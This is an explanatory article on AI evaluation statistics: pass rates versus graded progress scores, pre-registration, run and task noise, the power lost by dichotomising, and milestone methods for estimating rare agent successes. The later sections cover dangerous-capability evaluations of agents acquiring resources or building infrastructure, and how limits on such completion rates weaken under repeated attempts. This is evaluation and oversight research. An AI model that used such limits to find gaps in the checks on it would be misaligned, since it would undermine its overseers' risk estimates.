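# Partial-progress measures and pass rates as pre-registered targets in AI evaluation

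## Pass rates, progress measures and pre-registration

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and scores the results. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that meet a task's full success criterion. The alternative is a progress measure, a graded score of how far an attempt got, such as the number of steps completed. The choice matters most for agents, AI systems that work through long tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, because agents often fail a task after getting much of it right. It also matters to researchers who pre-register a study, which means putting its predictions, outcome measures and analysis plan on a public, dated record before they see the results, because they have to name the score they will use to judge whether their prediction held.

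In an invented example, two systems each make 20 attempts at a task with ten steps in a fixed order. System A stops after step 3 in 13 attempts, after step 2 in four and after step 5 in three. System B stops after step 8 in 12 attempts, after step 6 in five and after step 9 in three. Neither ever finishes, so both have a pass rate of zero. But A completes 3.1 steps on average and B completes 7.65, and B's worst attempt gets further than A's best.

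The step count doesn't show whether B will ever finish. Step 10 might be trivial, or it might need something B cannot do at all. The zero pass rates are also uncertain, since a standard 95% interval for 0 successes in 20 attempts reaches up to about 16%.

### The families of progress measure

The pass rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Papers on agents often call it pass@1, the probability that one attempt succeeds, and report it beside pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). For a pass rate, the grader only has to decide whether each attempt met the whole criterion. A progress measure requires more of the grader, and how much more depends on the kind of measure.

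Ordered steps suit tasks that must always be done in the same sequence. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026), a robotics paper, reports the share of attempts that completed each stage, and the share for the last stage is the pass rate. System B's shares would be 100% up to step 6, 75% for steps 7 and 8, 15% for step 9 and zero for step 10. They add up to 7.65, the average step count, so the pass rate is the last of ten terms in that sum. Each step has to be a milestone, a defined intermediate point that a grader can check. Strictly, a step count is an ordinal outcome, meaning that its categories have an order but the gaps between them need not be equal. Averaging step counts treats the gap between steps 3 and 4 as equal to the gap between steps 8 and 9.

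Many office tasks can be completed correctly in several ways, and requiring a fixed order of steps would penalise an agent for taking an unexpected route. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, therefore checks the computer's final state against about 27 unordered checkpoints per task. The grader must be able to inspect that state and avoid giving unearned credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check covers only the waypoints, a driving route gets the same score.

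A partial-progress score depends heavily on how checkpoints are combined. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on making documents, spreadsheets and slides. Each task is split into checkpoints, and each checkpoint into yes-or-no steps. One task, a slide deck on the history of video games, has four checkpoints of 6, 8, 4 and 4 steps. Suppose an agent gets one step wrong in every checkpoint except the one for the summary slide. It has completed 25% of the checkpoints but 86% of the steps, and its pass score is 0. The paper reports both partial scores and the average share of correct steps per checkpoint, which is also 86% here.

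A weighted rubric is a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines such a score as the sum of the weights of the subtasks an agent completed correctly, where all the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks gets 0.8 and an agent that completes one gets 0.1, while both get zero on pass@1. Choosing the weights requires a judgement about what matters in the task. Rubrics for written work usually contain items that no simple program can check, so an expert or a language model has to grade the output.

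Some tasks have no natural end point. For example, an engineer can nearly always make a program a little faster. Such tasks can be scored by distance from a reference result. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, rescales a raw result r as (r − b)/(c − b), where b is the baseline the agent starts from and c is a ceiling, an estimate of what current technology can attain, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. If a server handles 200 requests a second at the start, the ceiling is 600 and the agent reaches 300, the score is 25%. Some of the ceilings may be out of reach and agents may exceed others, so *OWE-Bench* warns against reading the scores as percentages of human capability. Reporting a pass rate on such a task also requires choosing a threshold.

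The probability that a model gives to the correct answer can serve as a score even when the model would have answered wrongly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses bits-per-byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the answer in bytes. Lower is better. A model that gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/256 scores 2 (8 bits divided by 4 bytes), and a model that gives it 1/16 scores 1. Nobody has to grade the answers, but the researcher needs a written reference answer and access to the model's probabilities. These requirements are hard to meet for a two-hour office task with many acceptable results.

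A progress score of any kind also depends on when the grader takes it. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents on live video games, uses the peak score from each attempt, so a later failure doesn't lower the result. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, the mean score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end of the run. But 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below a score they had reached earlier, mostly in games and puzzles, where a late move can ruin a good position. Peak and final scores would rank such runs differently.

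### Noise, floor effects and power

Noise is variation in a score that does not come from a real difference between systems. Some of it arises between runs, because language models generate text partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. With identical settings, the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Turning off the deliberate randomness did not make the results repeatable. Using a graded score does not remove this variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on business software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, though every run began from the same state.

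Noise between tasks comes from which tasks are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, the second is not reliably better, because a different and equally good set of 100 questions would typically change a model's total by about five. Comparing models question by question on the same test makes smaller differences detectable, as does averaging repeated answers. On a test of 164 programming problems, doing both cut the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

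Graders also disagree. Two human experts who marked the same answers for *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional reasoning tasks, reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and model judges was about 20 percentage points higher for yes-or-no verdicts than for a three-level scale with partial credit. That favours progress scores that add up many small yes-or-no items. *SWE Atlas* (2026) used narrow items of this kind, and a model judge that marked the same answers five times gave the same verdict each time on 99.2% of them, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) still found substantial noise when leading models checked detailed rubrics.

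Grader error can distort pass rates more than progress measures. The tasks of Gill and colleagues have about 25 steps each, and a pass requires every step to be correct. One wrong verdict on a flawless attempt lowers the share of correct steps by about 4 percentage points, but it turns the pass into a failure. A grader that judged each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a flawless attempt only about 78% of the time.

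A floor effect is the loss of information when nearly every attempt gets the lowest score. Systems A and B both have pass rates at the floor. Ten models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of the benchmark above, do too, because they did not fully solve a single task. Across all models in that test, 62.8% of runs earned partial credit without passing. A progress measure can also have a floor effect if most attempts fail at step 1, in which case counting steps adds little information.

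Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers use it to work out how many attempts they need. Suppose that A's true completion rate is 1% and B's is 5%. With 20 attempts each, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, only if it is at least five completions to none. B would complete five or more attempts in about one study out of 400. The study therefore has almost no power to detect the difference in pass rates, and finding no significant difference would be little evidence that the rates are the same.

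### What a registration fixes in advance

Researchers can easily rerun an AI experiment, varying the prompt, the model, the settings and the scoring until they get the result they want. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports a simulation of 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), in which the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule before they collect data, along with the grader's version and instructions if a language model does the grading.

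The terms "primary outcome" and "secondary outcome" come from medicine. The primary outcome is the one result, named in advance, that decides whether a study's main prediction held. Secondary outcomes are also named in advance and help readers interpret the study, but they do not decide the main prediction. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised medical trials, researchers must specify the scale, the exact quantity for each participant, how they will combine participants' results, and the time point. One of its examples applies a pass mark to a graded depression scale by measuring the share of patients whose score fell by at least half. Researchers who write only "We will measure progress" for an AI agent likewise leave open whether they will report graded scores or a pass rate.

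A confirmatory analysis follows the registered plan and tests a prediction. Researchers choose a post-hoc analysis after seeing some or all of the data. It is part of exploratory work, which looks for patterns and suggests new predictions. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) specified in its protocol, registered on March 25, 2026, that the first eligible model released afterwards would be the confirmatory test. That model was Grok 4.20, and five later models served as exploratory follow-ups.

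The prediction "B will make more progress than A" is hard to falsify unless it specifies a measure. If B loses on completed checkpoints, it may still win on steps, on peak score, or at the one-hour mark. If five independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Real progress measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, though still above 5%.

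*Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a small classifier could predict a language model's upcoming choices from its internal activity. The pre-registered target required the classifier to beat four baselines at once. It beat only one, so the registered verdict was "not met". A baseline that used the text and the observed choice scored 0.195, against the classifier's 0.020. Under a looser rule, the study could have presented the win over one baseline as its main result. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* argues that even registered tests in psychology rarely state unambiguous criteria for when a prediction has failed.

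Some post-hoc analyses are still worthwhile. Mayo (2026) argues in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* that an analysis should be judged by its severity, meaning whether it would very probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. A search through a whole DNA database can meet that standard even though nobody named the suspect beforehand, because a false match is so unlikely. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* goes further and denies that valid statistical inference needs pre-registration at all. But picking the most flattering of several progress scores is a much weaker test than a DNA match, and a reader who sees only the chosen score cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

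### Tracking improvement and deciding a prediction

A progress measure tracks improvement if systems that score higher are better at the task and if partial progress later turns into completions, both of which are empirical questions. Researchers who use a progress measure in place of completion are using a surrogate outcome, a measure assumed to predict the result that matters. That assumption can be wrong. Gill and colleagues judged one slide deck practically unusable, although the best agent they tested got 59% of the steps right on it.

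Whether a study should register a partial-progress measure as its primary outcome also depends on the study's purpose. A score might track improvement well and still be the wrong primary outcome for a buyer who pays only for finished work. But a study of how agents get past early obstacles could sensibly register a step count before anyone knows whether the extra steps lead to completed tasks, provided its prediction is about steps.

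Benchmarks differ in whether they report pass rates, progress scores or both. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports a success rate and a task score that reaches 100 if and only if the attempt succeeds, because a progress score alone can reward work that never completes the task. *OSWorld 2.0* uses full completion as its primary metric and also reports a partial score. Its best agent scored 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on partial completion. *The World Won't Wait* scores only progress. *Beyond pass@1* makes its weighted subtask score the primary metric when pass^k is near zero. A pre-registration that used this rule would have to define "near zero" as a number before the first run.

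## Statistical theory: what is lost when a graded outcome becomes pass or fail

If system A completes the task in 1% of attempts and system B in 5%, a study needs about 280 attempts with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in pass rates. Their step counts differ so much that 20 attempts are plenty. Statisticians in medicine and psychology have studied the general problem for decades, because researchers in those fields often dichotomise graded measurements, meaning they split them into two categories.

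### Cutting a normal score in two

In the simplest case, two systems' scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and one system's mean is slightly higher. An experimenter who keeps the scores from n attempts estimates a system's mean with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1/n. An experimenter who records only whether each score exceeded a cut-off gets a pass rate p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

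A small shift in the mean changes the pass rate by h times the shift, where h is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. Dividing the pass rate's error by h therefore converts it to the units of the original score, and the variance becomes p(1 − p)/(h²n). Statistical information is one divided by the variance, so the fraction that survives the cut is

h² / (p(1 − p)).

For a cut at the median, p is 1/2 and h is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The fraction is then 2/π, about 64%, and the experimenter needs 1.57 times as many attempts to detect the same difference. A cut further out keeps less:

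| Pass rate at the cut-off | Information kept | Attempts needed, relative to the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 7% | 13.9 times |

Several papers report versions of this result. In *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983), Cohen calculated that splitting one of two related variables at its mean loses as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the cases. Splitting both is equivalent to discarding 60%, which would apply to a study that sorted models into small and large and also scored them pass or fail. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, put the loss from a median split at a third of the data. A technical appendix to *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey study, gives the 1.57-fold figure and adds that counting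 only the top answer on a rating scale usually loses more than a median split. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) also found a loss in a model of measurements taken at different places, and it was largest when the share above the cut-off was close to 0% or 100%.

The dependence on p makes studies harder to compare. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* covers memory tests that record only whether a person remembered to do something. It treats the underlying ability as continuous and gives the factor by which such scoring shrinks an observed difference, h/√(p(1 − p)), the square root of the fraction above. The same difference in ability therefore looks smaller on a very hard or very easy test than on one that half the participants pass. For this reason alone, two AI benchmarks of unequal difficulty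 could give different estimates of the same improvement.

A coarse progress measure can still avoid most of the loss. Altman and Royston note that four or five categories can lose little. For a normal score and equally large groups, four categories keep 86% of the information and five keep 90%. The analyst can also avoid assuming equal gaps between categories by using tests that rely only on the order of the results. When the data are normal, these tests keep about 95% of the efficiency of a test on the raw values, according to *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*.

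*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows the loss on real model outputs. The study compared Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with two compressed versions of it on TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, and scored each answer by how closely its wording matched an accepted answer. The average score was 59.2% for the original and 55.3% and 58.2% for the compressed versions. A test on the graded scores gave p-values (the probability of a drop at least that large if the models were equally good) of 0.00001 and 0.0014. Turning each score into a pass or fail at 0.5 raised the p-values to 0.042 and 0.047, just below the usual 5% limit. This is one dataset, and a p-value is not a measure of power, but the increase is in the direction the theory predicts.

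Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, writes that reducing a graded outcome to pass or fail means a clinical trial needs at least 40% more patients, and many more if researchers choose the cut-off badly. Senn accepts that some categories are natural, such as whether an infection has been cured. Whether a task was finished is often a natural category too, but Senn's other objection still applies. When a response rate rises by eight percentage points, readers are tempted to conclude that the treatment helped 8% of patients, when every patient may have improved by the same amount and only some of them crossed the cut-off.

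### A ten-step task

An agent's step count rarely follows a bell curve, so this example does not assume one. Suppose a task has ten steps in a fixed order and an attempt ends at the first failed step. An agent passes each step it reaches with probability 0.70, and a new version raises that probability to 0.80.

The pass rate is the chance of completing a step once it is reached, raised to the tenth power, so it rises from 0.70¹⁰, or 2.8%, for the old version to 0.80¹⁰, or 10.7%, for the new one. The mean number of steps completed is the sum of the shares of attempts that complete each step, which is 0.70 + 0.70² + … + 0.70¹⁰, or 2.27, for the old version and 3.57 for the new one.

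The number of runs that each version needs is approximately

n = 7.85(v₁ + v₂)/d²,

where d is the difference between the two means, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the score from a single run. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, and the extra 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of getting there.

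For the pass rate, the variances are 0.027 and 0.096 and the difference is 0.079, so each version needs about 155 runs. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the formula, would need about 180. For the step count, the variances are 6.39 and 10.80 and the difference is 1.30, so each version needs only about 80 runs. Estimating the chance of passing a step directly from all the steps attempted would also take about 80 runs, so the step count is close to the best possible summary here.

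Graded scoring halves the number of runs needed here, a smaller reduction than the normal curve would suggest. If the improvement shifted a normal distribution by a fixed amount, pass-or-fail scoring would need about 3.6 times as many runs at a pass rate of around 7%. Here it needs 1.9 times as many, because small gains multiply over ten steps. This multiplication makes completions rare but unusually sensitive to a general improvement, so the share of attempts that finish nearly quadruples while the average step count rises by 57%.

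A different cut-off would recover part of the loss. If the researcher counted an attempt as a success once it completed step 5, each version would need about 111 runs. But the researcher would have to choose step 5 in advance, because keeping whichever cut-off gives the smallest p-value exaggerates the difference, as Altman and Royston warn.

### Where the improvement happens

Now suppose the agent passes each of the first nine steps with probability 0.9, before and after the change, and only the probability of passing the last step improves, from 0.3 to 0.7. The pass rate rises from 11.6% to 27.1%. Detecting the improvement takes about 99 runs per version using the pass rate and about 8,600 using the step count.

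Only the last of the ten shares changes, and that share is the pass rate, so d is 0.155 for both measures. But the step count also varies with how far each attempt got through the first nine steps, which is unrelated to the improvement, and this makes its variance 87 times that of the pass-or-fail result.

Moving the improved step to a different place in the sequence leaves the pass rate unchanged, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. It changes the step count a great deal:

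| Step that improves from 0.3 to 0.7 | Runs needed, pass rate | Runs needed, step count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 35 |
| 4 | 99 | 73 |
| 5 | 99 | 108 |
| 7 | 99 | 313 |
| 10 | 99 | about 8,600 |

An improvement at step 1 raises all ten shares because it lets more attempts reach every later step, while an improvement at step 10 raises only the last share.

The step count needs fewer runs than the pass rate when the ratio of their gains is larger than the ratio of their standard deviations, using v₁ + v₂ for each. The step count's gain is the sum of the rises in all ten shares, and the pass rate's gain is the rise in the last share. When every step improved from 0.70 to 0.80, the step count rose 16.5 times as much as the pass rate and its standard deviation was 11.8 times as large, so it needed fewer runs. When only the last step improved, the two measures rose equally but the step count's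 standard deviation was 9.3 times as large, so it needed more runs. Graded scoring therefore helps when the improvement is spread over the steps or comes early, and hurts when it comes at the end.

Stroke researchers have reached much the same conclusion about scales that run from full recovery to death. *Optimal end points for acute stroke therapy trials* calls splitting the scale at a fixed point the least efficient analysis, unless the treatment's effects cluster at one or a few transitions that researchers can name in advance. Bath, Lees and colleagues write in *Statistical Analysis of the Primary Outcome in Acute Stroke Trials* that such a split also usually requires a larger sample.

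A researcher can sometimes tell from the change itself which case applies. A model that makes fewer careless errors should improve at most steps, while a fix to the way an agent submits its finished file can only affect the last step. If the researcher knows that only step 10 will improve, two other methods are better than either measure. Scoring only the attempts that reach step 10 would take about 54 runs per version, and starting every run at step 10 would take 21. But researchers often don't know where the improvement will be, and a measure chosen for one pattern can be nearly useless for another.

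A step count can have high power even when no run can complete the task. If the first nine steps improve from 0.70 to 0.80 but step 10 is impossible for both versions, about 82 runs are still enough to detect the improvement.

### How noisy pass rates are in practice

These examples concern repeated runs of a single task. A benchmark averages over many tasks, which makes its pass rate steadier, though often not steady enough for the gains that developers report. Bjarnason and colleagues used their repeated runs of coding agents to work out how many runs a comparison needs, where one run means attempting all 500 software repairs once. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At 80% power and the 5% level, each agent needs the following number of runs:

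| True gain in pass rate | Least noisy agent (0.7 points) | Median (1.5 points) | Noisiest agent (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting a one-point gain takes 18,000 attempts per agent. Detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs, or 15 if the power is raised to 95%. The smallest entries are probably too low, because the calculation treats the standard deviation as known, and nobody can estimate it from a single run.

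One of their examples shows how this noise arises. Two runs of the same model, with deliberate randomness turned off, produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or word fragments) of a repair and then diverged in phrasing. One run searched a specific file and the other searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first run inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed, while the second succeeded. The pass rate counts one failure and one success, whereas a progress measure with a milestone for finding the file would have given both runs some credit.

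Repeated runs do nothing about the noise between tasks, which can be the larger problem when the task set is small. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of noise for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. They write the variance of a benchmark score as

(b + w/R)/N,

where N is the number of problems and R the number of runs per problem. The term b is the variance between problems in the model's chance of passing, and w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only w/R. Even unlimited runs can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of no more than 1 + w/b, compared with a single run.

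The median of this factor was 1.34, so endless repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that gained most. Repetition helped little because a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. After allowing for both kinds of noise, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models adjacent in their ranking.

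They also describe the tempting mistake of treating the 495 results from five runs on 99 problems as independent observations. The resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems of the same kind. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, it is about twice as wide as it should be, because it includes the differences in difficulty between them as noise.

The 14% figure won't carry over to every benchmark. Zhou and colleagues tested single answers rather than agents, and they used a low randomness setting, which reduces the variation between runs. For a rough comparison, one of the agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues had a mean pass rate of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies a factor of about 2 and intervals up to 29% narrower. That estimate rests on only ten runs, but it suggests that repetition narrows intervals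 more for agents than for single answers.

Averaging several answers per task helps more when the aim is to compare two similar systems on the same tasks. Wang found that the noise between runs is then usually larger than the noise between tasks. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Zhou and colleagues, because a hard task lowers both systems' scores and most of its effect cancels in the difference, while the noise from separate runs doesn't cancel. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on the same 500 repairs, the task noise was about a sixth of the run noise, and averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error to about a quarter. Kübler and colleagues give a typical case in which two models each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them. Comparing the models question by question makes the variance of the difference about a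 fifth of what it would be if they had answered separate sets of questions.

A researcher who wants to know how good one system is should usually add tasks, and one who wants to know whether a small change helped should usually add runs. But a new task with a reliable grader may be far more expensive than another run of an old one. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, repeating tasks becomes worthwhile once a new task costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per task is best when a new task costs about as much as 88 runs.

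Some tasks add almost nothing to a comparison of pass rates, however many times an agent repeats them. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 on which its result never changed. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept most of the questions on which compressed versions of the model gave a different result from the original. In a hard agent benchmark, most tasks with unchanging results are failures, and a graded score might still detect a difference on them.

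Wang argues that as benchmarks get smaller and harder, they will probably need to draw more information from each task, because an agent may work on a task for a long time and return a single bit, pass or fail. In the ten-step example with a 2.8% pass rate, the pass-or-fail result carries only about 0.19 bits on average, because nearly every run fails, while the step count carries about 2.9. But bits measure only how varied the results are. When the improvement was confined to the last step, the step count carried 3.2 bits and the pass-or-fail result 0.5, yet the step count needed 87 times as many runs to detect it.

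## Simulations and repeated trials that compare the two measures

The ten-step example assumed that an agent has to pass every step in a fixed order. When that is true, researchers can use the intermediate steps both to grade an attempt and to estimate a completion rate that is too low to measure directly. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, for example, researchers would have to run 10,000 attempts, on average, to see one success. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) used intermediate steps to estimate how likely an agent was to complete tasks such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure, at which the models of the time rarely succeeded.

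### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues first ran the whole task several times. If no run succeeded, they divided the task into milestones and started the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, as if it had already passed the earlier ones. They then multiplied the results:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given M₁ to Mₙ₋₁).

An agent that passes three milestones with probabilities of 1/10, 1/5 and 1/20 has an estimated completion rate of 1/1,000. (The original method adds a Bayesian adjustment, which keeps the estimate above zero when every attempt at a milestone fails.)

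The estimate improves because of the extra attempts at later milestones, which complete runs rarely reach. Recording milestones during complete runs would not improve it alone. If 20 of 100 runs pass the first milestone and two of those 20 pass the second, multiplying the two rates gives 20/100 × 2/20, or 2/100, which is the same as the pass rate.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) simulated a task with two milestones, each with a pass probability of 1/20, so the completion rate was 1/400. In 100 complete runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. The milestone method instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone. Over ten million simulated experiments, its estimates had 9.5 times less variance than those from complete runs. An experiment with 100 complete runs would also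 give an estimate of zero 78% of the time, compared with about 1% for the simple product of milestone rates.

This comparison assumes that a complete run uses the same resources as two milestone attempts. If evaluators stop each run as soon as it fails, complete runs use fewer resources, and the advantage at equal resource use falls to about fivefold.

Adding milestones reduces the variance, but with diminishing returns. With 100 attempts at each milestone, splitting the same 1/400 chance of success into four equally hard milestones would reduce the variance 27-fold, eight would reduce it 43-fold and sixteen 53-fold. Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate never has more variance than the pass rate from the same number of complete runs. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the inequality also holds for the exact variance.

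### Ten tasks with 100 runs each

The group then tried the method on ten short tasks, using GPT-4o for six and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for four. In one task the agent followed clues through a series of folders, and in another it calculated quantities of freon, a refrigerant. The agent had to submit an intermediate answer at each milestone so that a program could check it. It made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from states that the model had reached in its own successful attempts.

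Højmark and colleagues graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, as the method assumes. The completion rate then fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven. The results for three tasks were:

| Task (number of milestones) | Completion rate, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Completion rate, final answer only |
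|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script editing (2) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Folder hunt (5) | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Freon quantities (2) | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |

All seven misses were underestimates. On two of those tasks, the completion rate exceeded the upper limit by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. But it exceeded the limit by 31 points on the folder hunt and by 26 on the freon task.

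Script editing was the only task where the estimate missed under strict grading. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, and their solutions were poor, so attempts at the second milestone started from bad states. Changing only the starting state, to a human-written solution, raised the estimate about fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4.3%. One success in 100 complete runs is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

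### Routes that milestones miss

On the freon task, a third of all runs reached the right final answer without producing the right intermediate answers in the right order. The group found several reasons for this.

Agents can complete some steps in a different order from the milestones. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, the milestones listed signing up for a data service before installing a piece of software, though either could have come first. Agents can also skip steps. One intermediate question in the ten tasks had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. In a problem about running speeds, a model worked in marathons per hour, although the milestones used kilometres per hour. The grader also could not detect some progress because the agent forgot to submit an answer, used the wrong syntax, or guessed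 the output of a long program without running it.

Step counts also penalise unexpected routes, but a scoring rule can correct this by giving every completed attempt full marks. That rule doesn't fix the milestone method, because multiplying the milestone rates leaves out every route that skips a milestone.

The group expected the method to work only on a narrow range of tasks with one plausible route. Their example was setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address. Fixing several bugs in a program has no set order, and there are many ways to build a website for playing chess. They thought the method would become less useful as evaluations became more complex.

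Engineers who study rare failures use a related technique, subset simulation, in which the stages are thresholds on a single score. Anything that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.5, so no route can skip a stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method that sets each threshold from the scores of the current samples. The method discards the samples below the threshold, copies and alters the rest, and multiplies together the share of samples kept at each stage. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to prompts that lead to increasingly severe model behaviour. Using either approach on an agent task would require a score whose top range means the task is complete, whatever route the agent took.

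### What a record of failures can rule out

Phuong and colleagues also used milestones to put an upper limit on the completion rate of an agent that never passed a milestone. On a task named "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Forty failed runs of the complete task would show only that the completion rate was below 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures spread evenly over four milestones are compatible with a pass probability of up to 8.8% at every milestone, and multiplying these four probabilities gives an upper limit of 0.006%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the multiplication, which assumes that the agent cannot complete the task without passing every milestone.

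In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this record to see what it implies about a campaign of many attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports a completion probability of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at single milestones, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and that 1% limit holds for only up to 10 attempts.

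With B attempts and a small pass probability p at each milestone, the completion probability is roughly Bp⁴ if failures erase all progress and (Bp)⁴/24 if they erase none. Doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk of completion in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

Both guarantees assume that the agent cannot skip or replace a milestone, and that it performs no better from the states it reaches in real use than from the prepared states. The test checks neither assumption, and the results of Højmark and colleagues give reason to doubt both.

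### Counting an expert's help

If the agent never passed a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used a human expert's help to estimate its chance of success, a method they called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent had to act, they sampled N actions and ranked them by the probability the model gave them. The expert then chose the first one that seemed to make progress. Choosing the action in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first action counted as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. A total of b bits corresponds to a completion probability of 2⁻ᵇ. An expert who chose positions 1, 1 and 3 would have given 5.6 bits of help, for an estimated probability of 1/48.

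The formula treats 1/(i(i + 1)) as the prior probability that the expert will need position i. These probabilities sum to 1 over all positions, and the negative base-2 logarithm of each is the number of bits needed to specify that position.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can convert these bits into a reliable completion probability, because every action adds at least 1 bit, however easy it is. Adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", hardly changes its completion rate, but enough of them would raise its bit total to that of a hard task. Any formula would then have to give both tasks the same probability.

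They also describe the error in terms of importance sampling, in which a researcher samples from a distribution that makes a rare event common, then corrects the estimate with weights. The correct weight for an action is its probability under the model alone divided by its probability when the expert chooses. If nearly every sampled action would make progress, the correct weight is close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2.

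In a baseline task where the agent repeatedly doubled a number, the model completed 96% of runs, but expert best-of-N estimated 0.4%, which is what eight steps at 1 bit each would produce. Across the ten tasks, the method's estimates were on average 55 percentage points below the final-answer rate. They would have been even lower if the group had included the expert-assisted runs that failed.

As an alternative, the group proposed the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert counts how many of the sampled actions would make progress, then continues from the best one. If three of ten would make progress, the step has a pass probability of about 0.3, and the researchers multiply the probabilities of the steps as in the milestone method. The calculation assumes that an action the expert rejects never leads to success, although agents can correct their own mistakes. It also assumes that all the accepted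 actions leave the agent equally well placed, although the run continues only from the best one.

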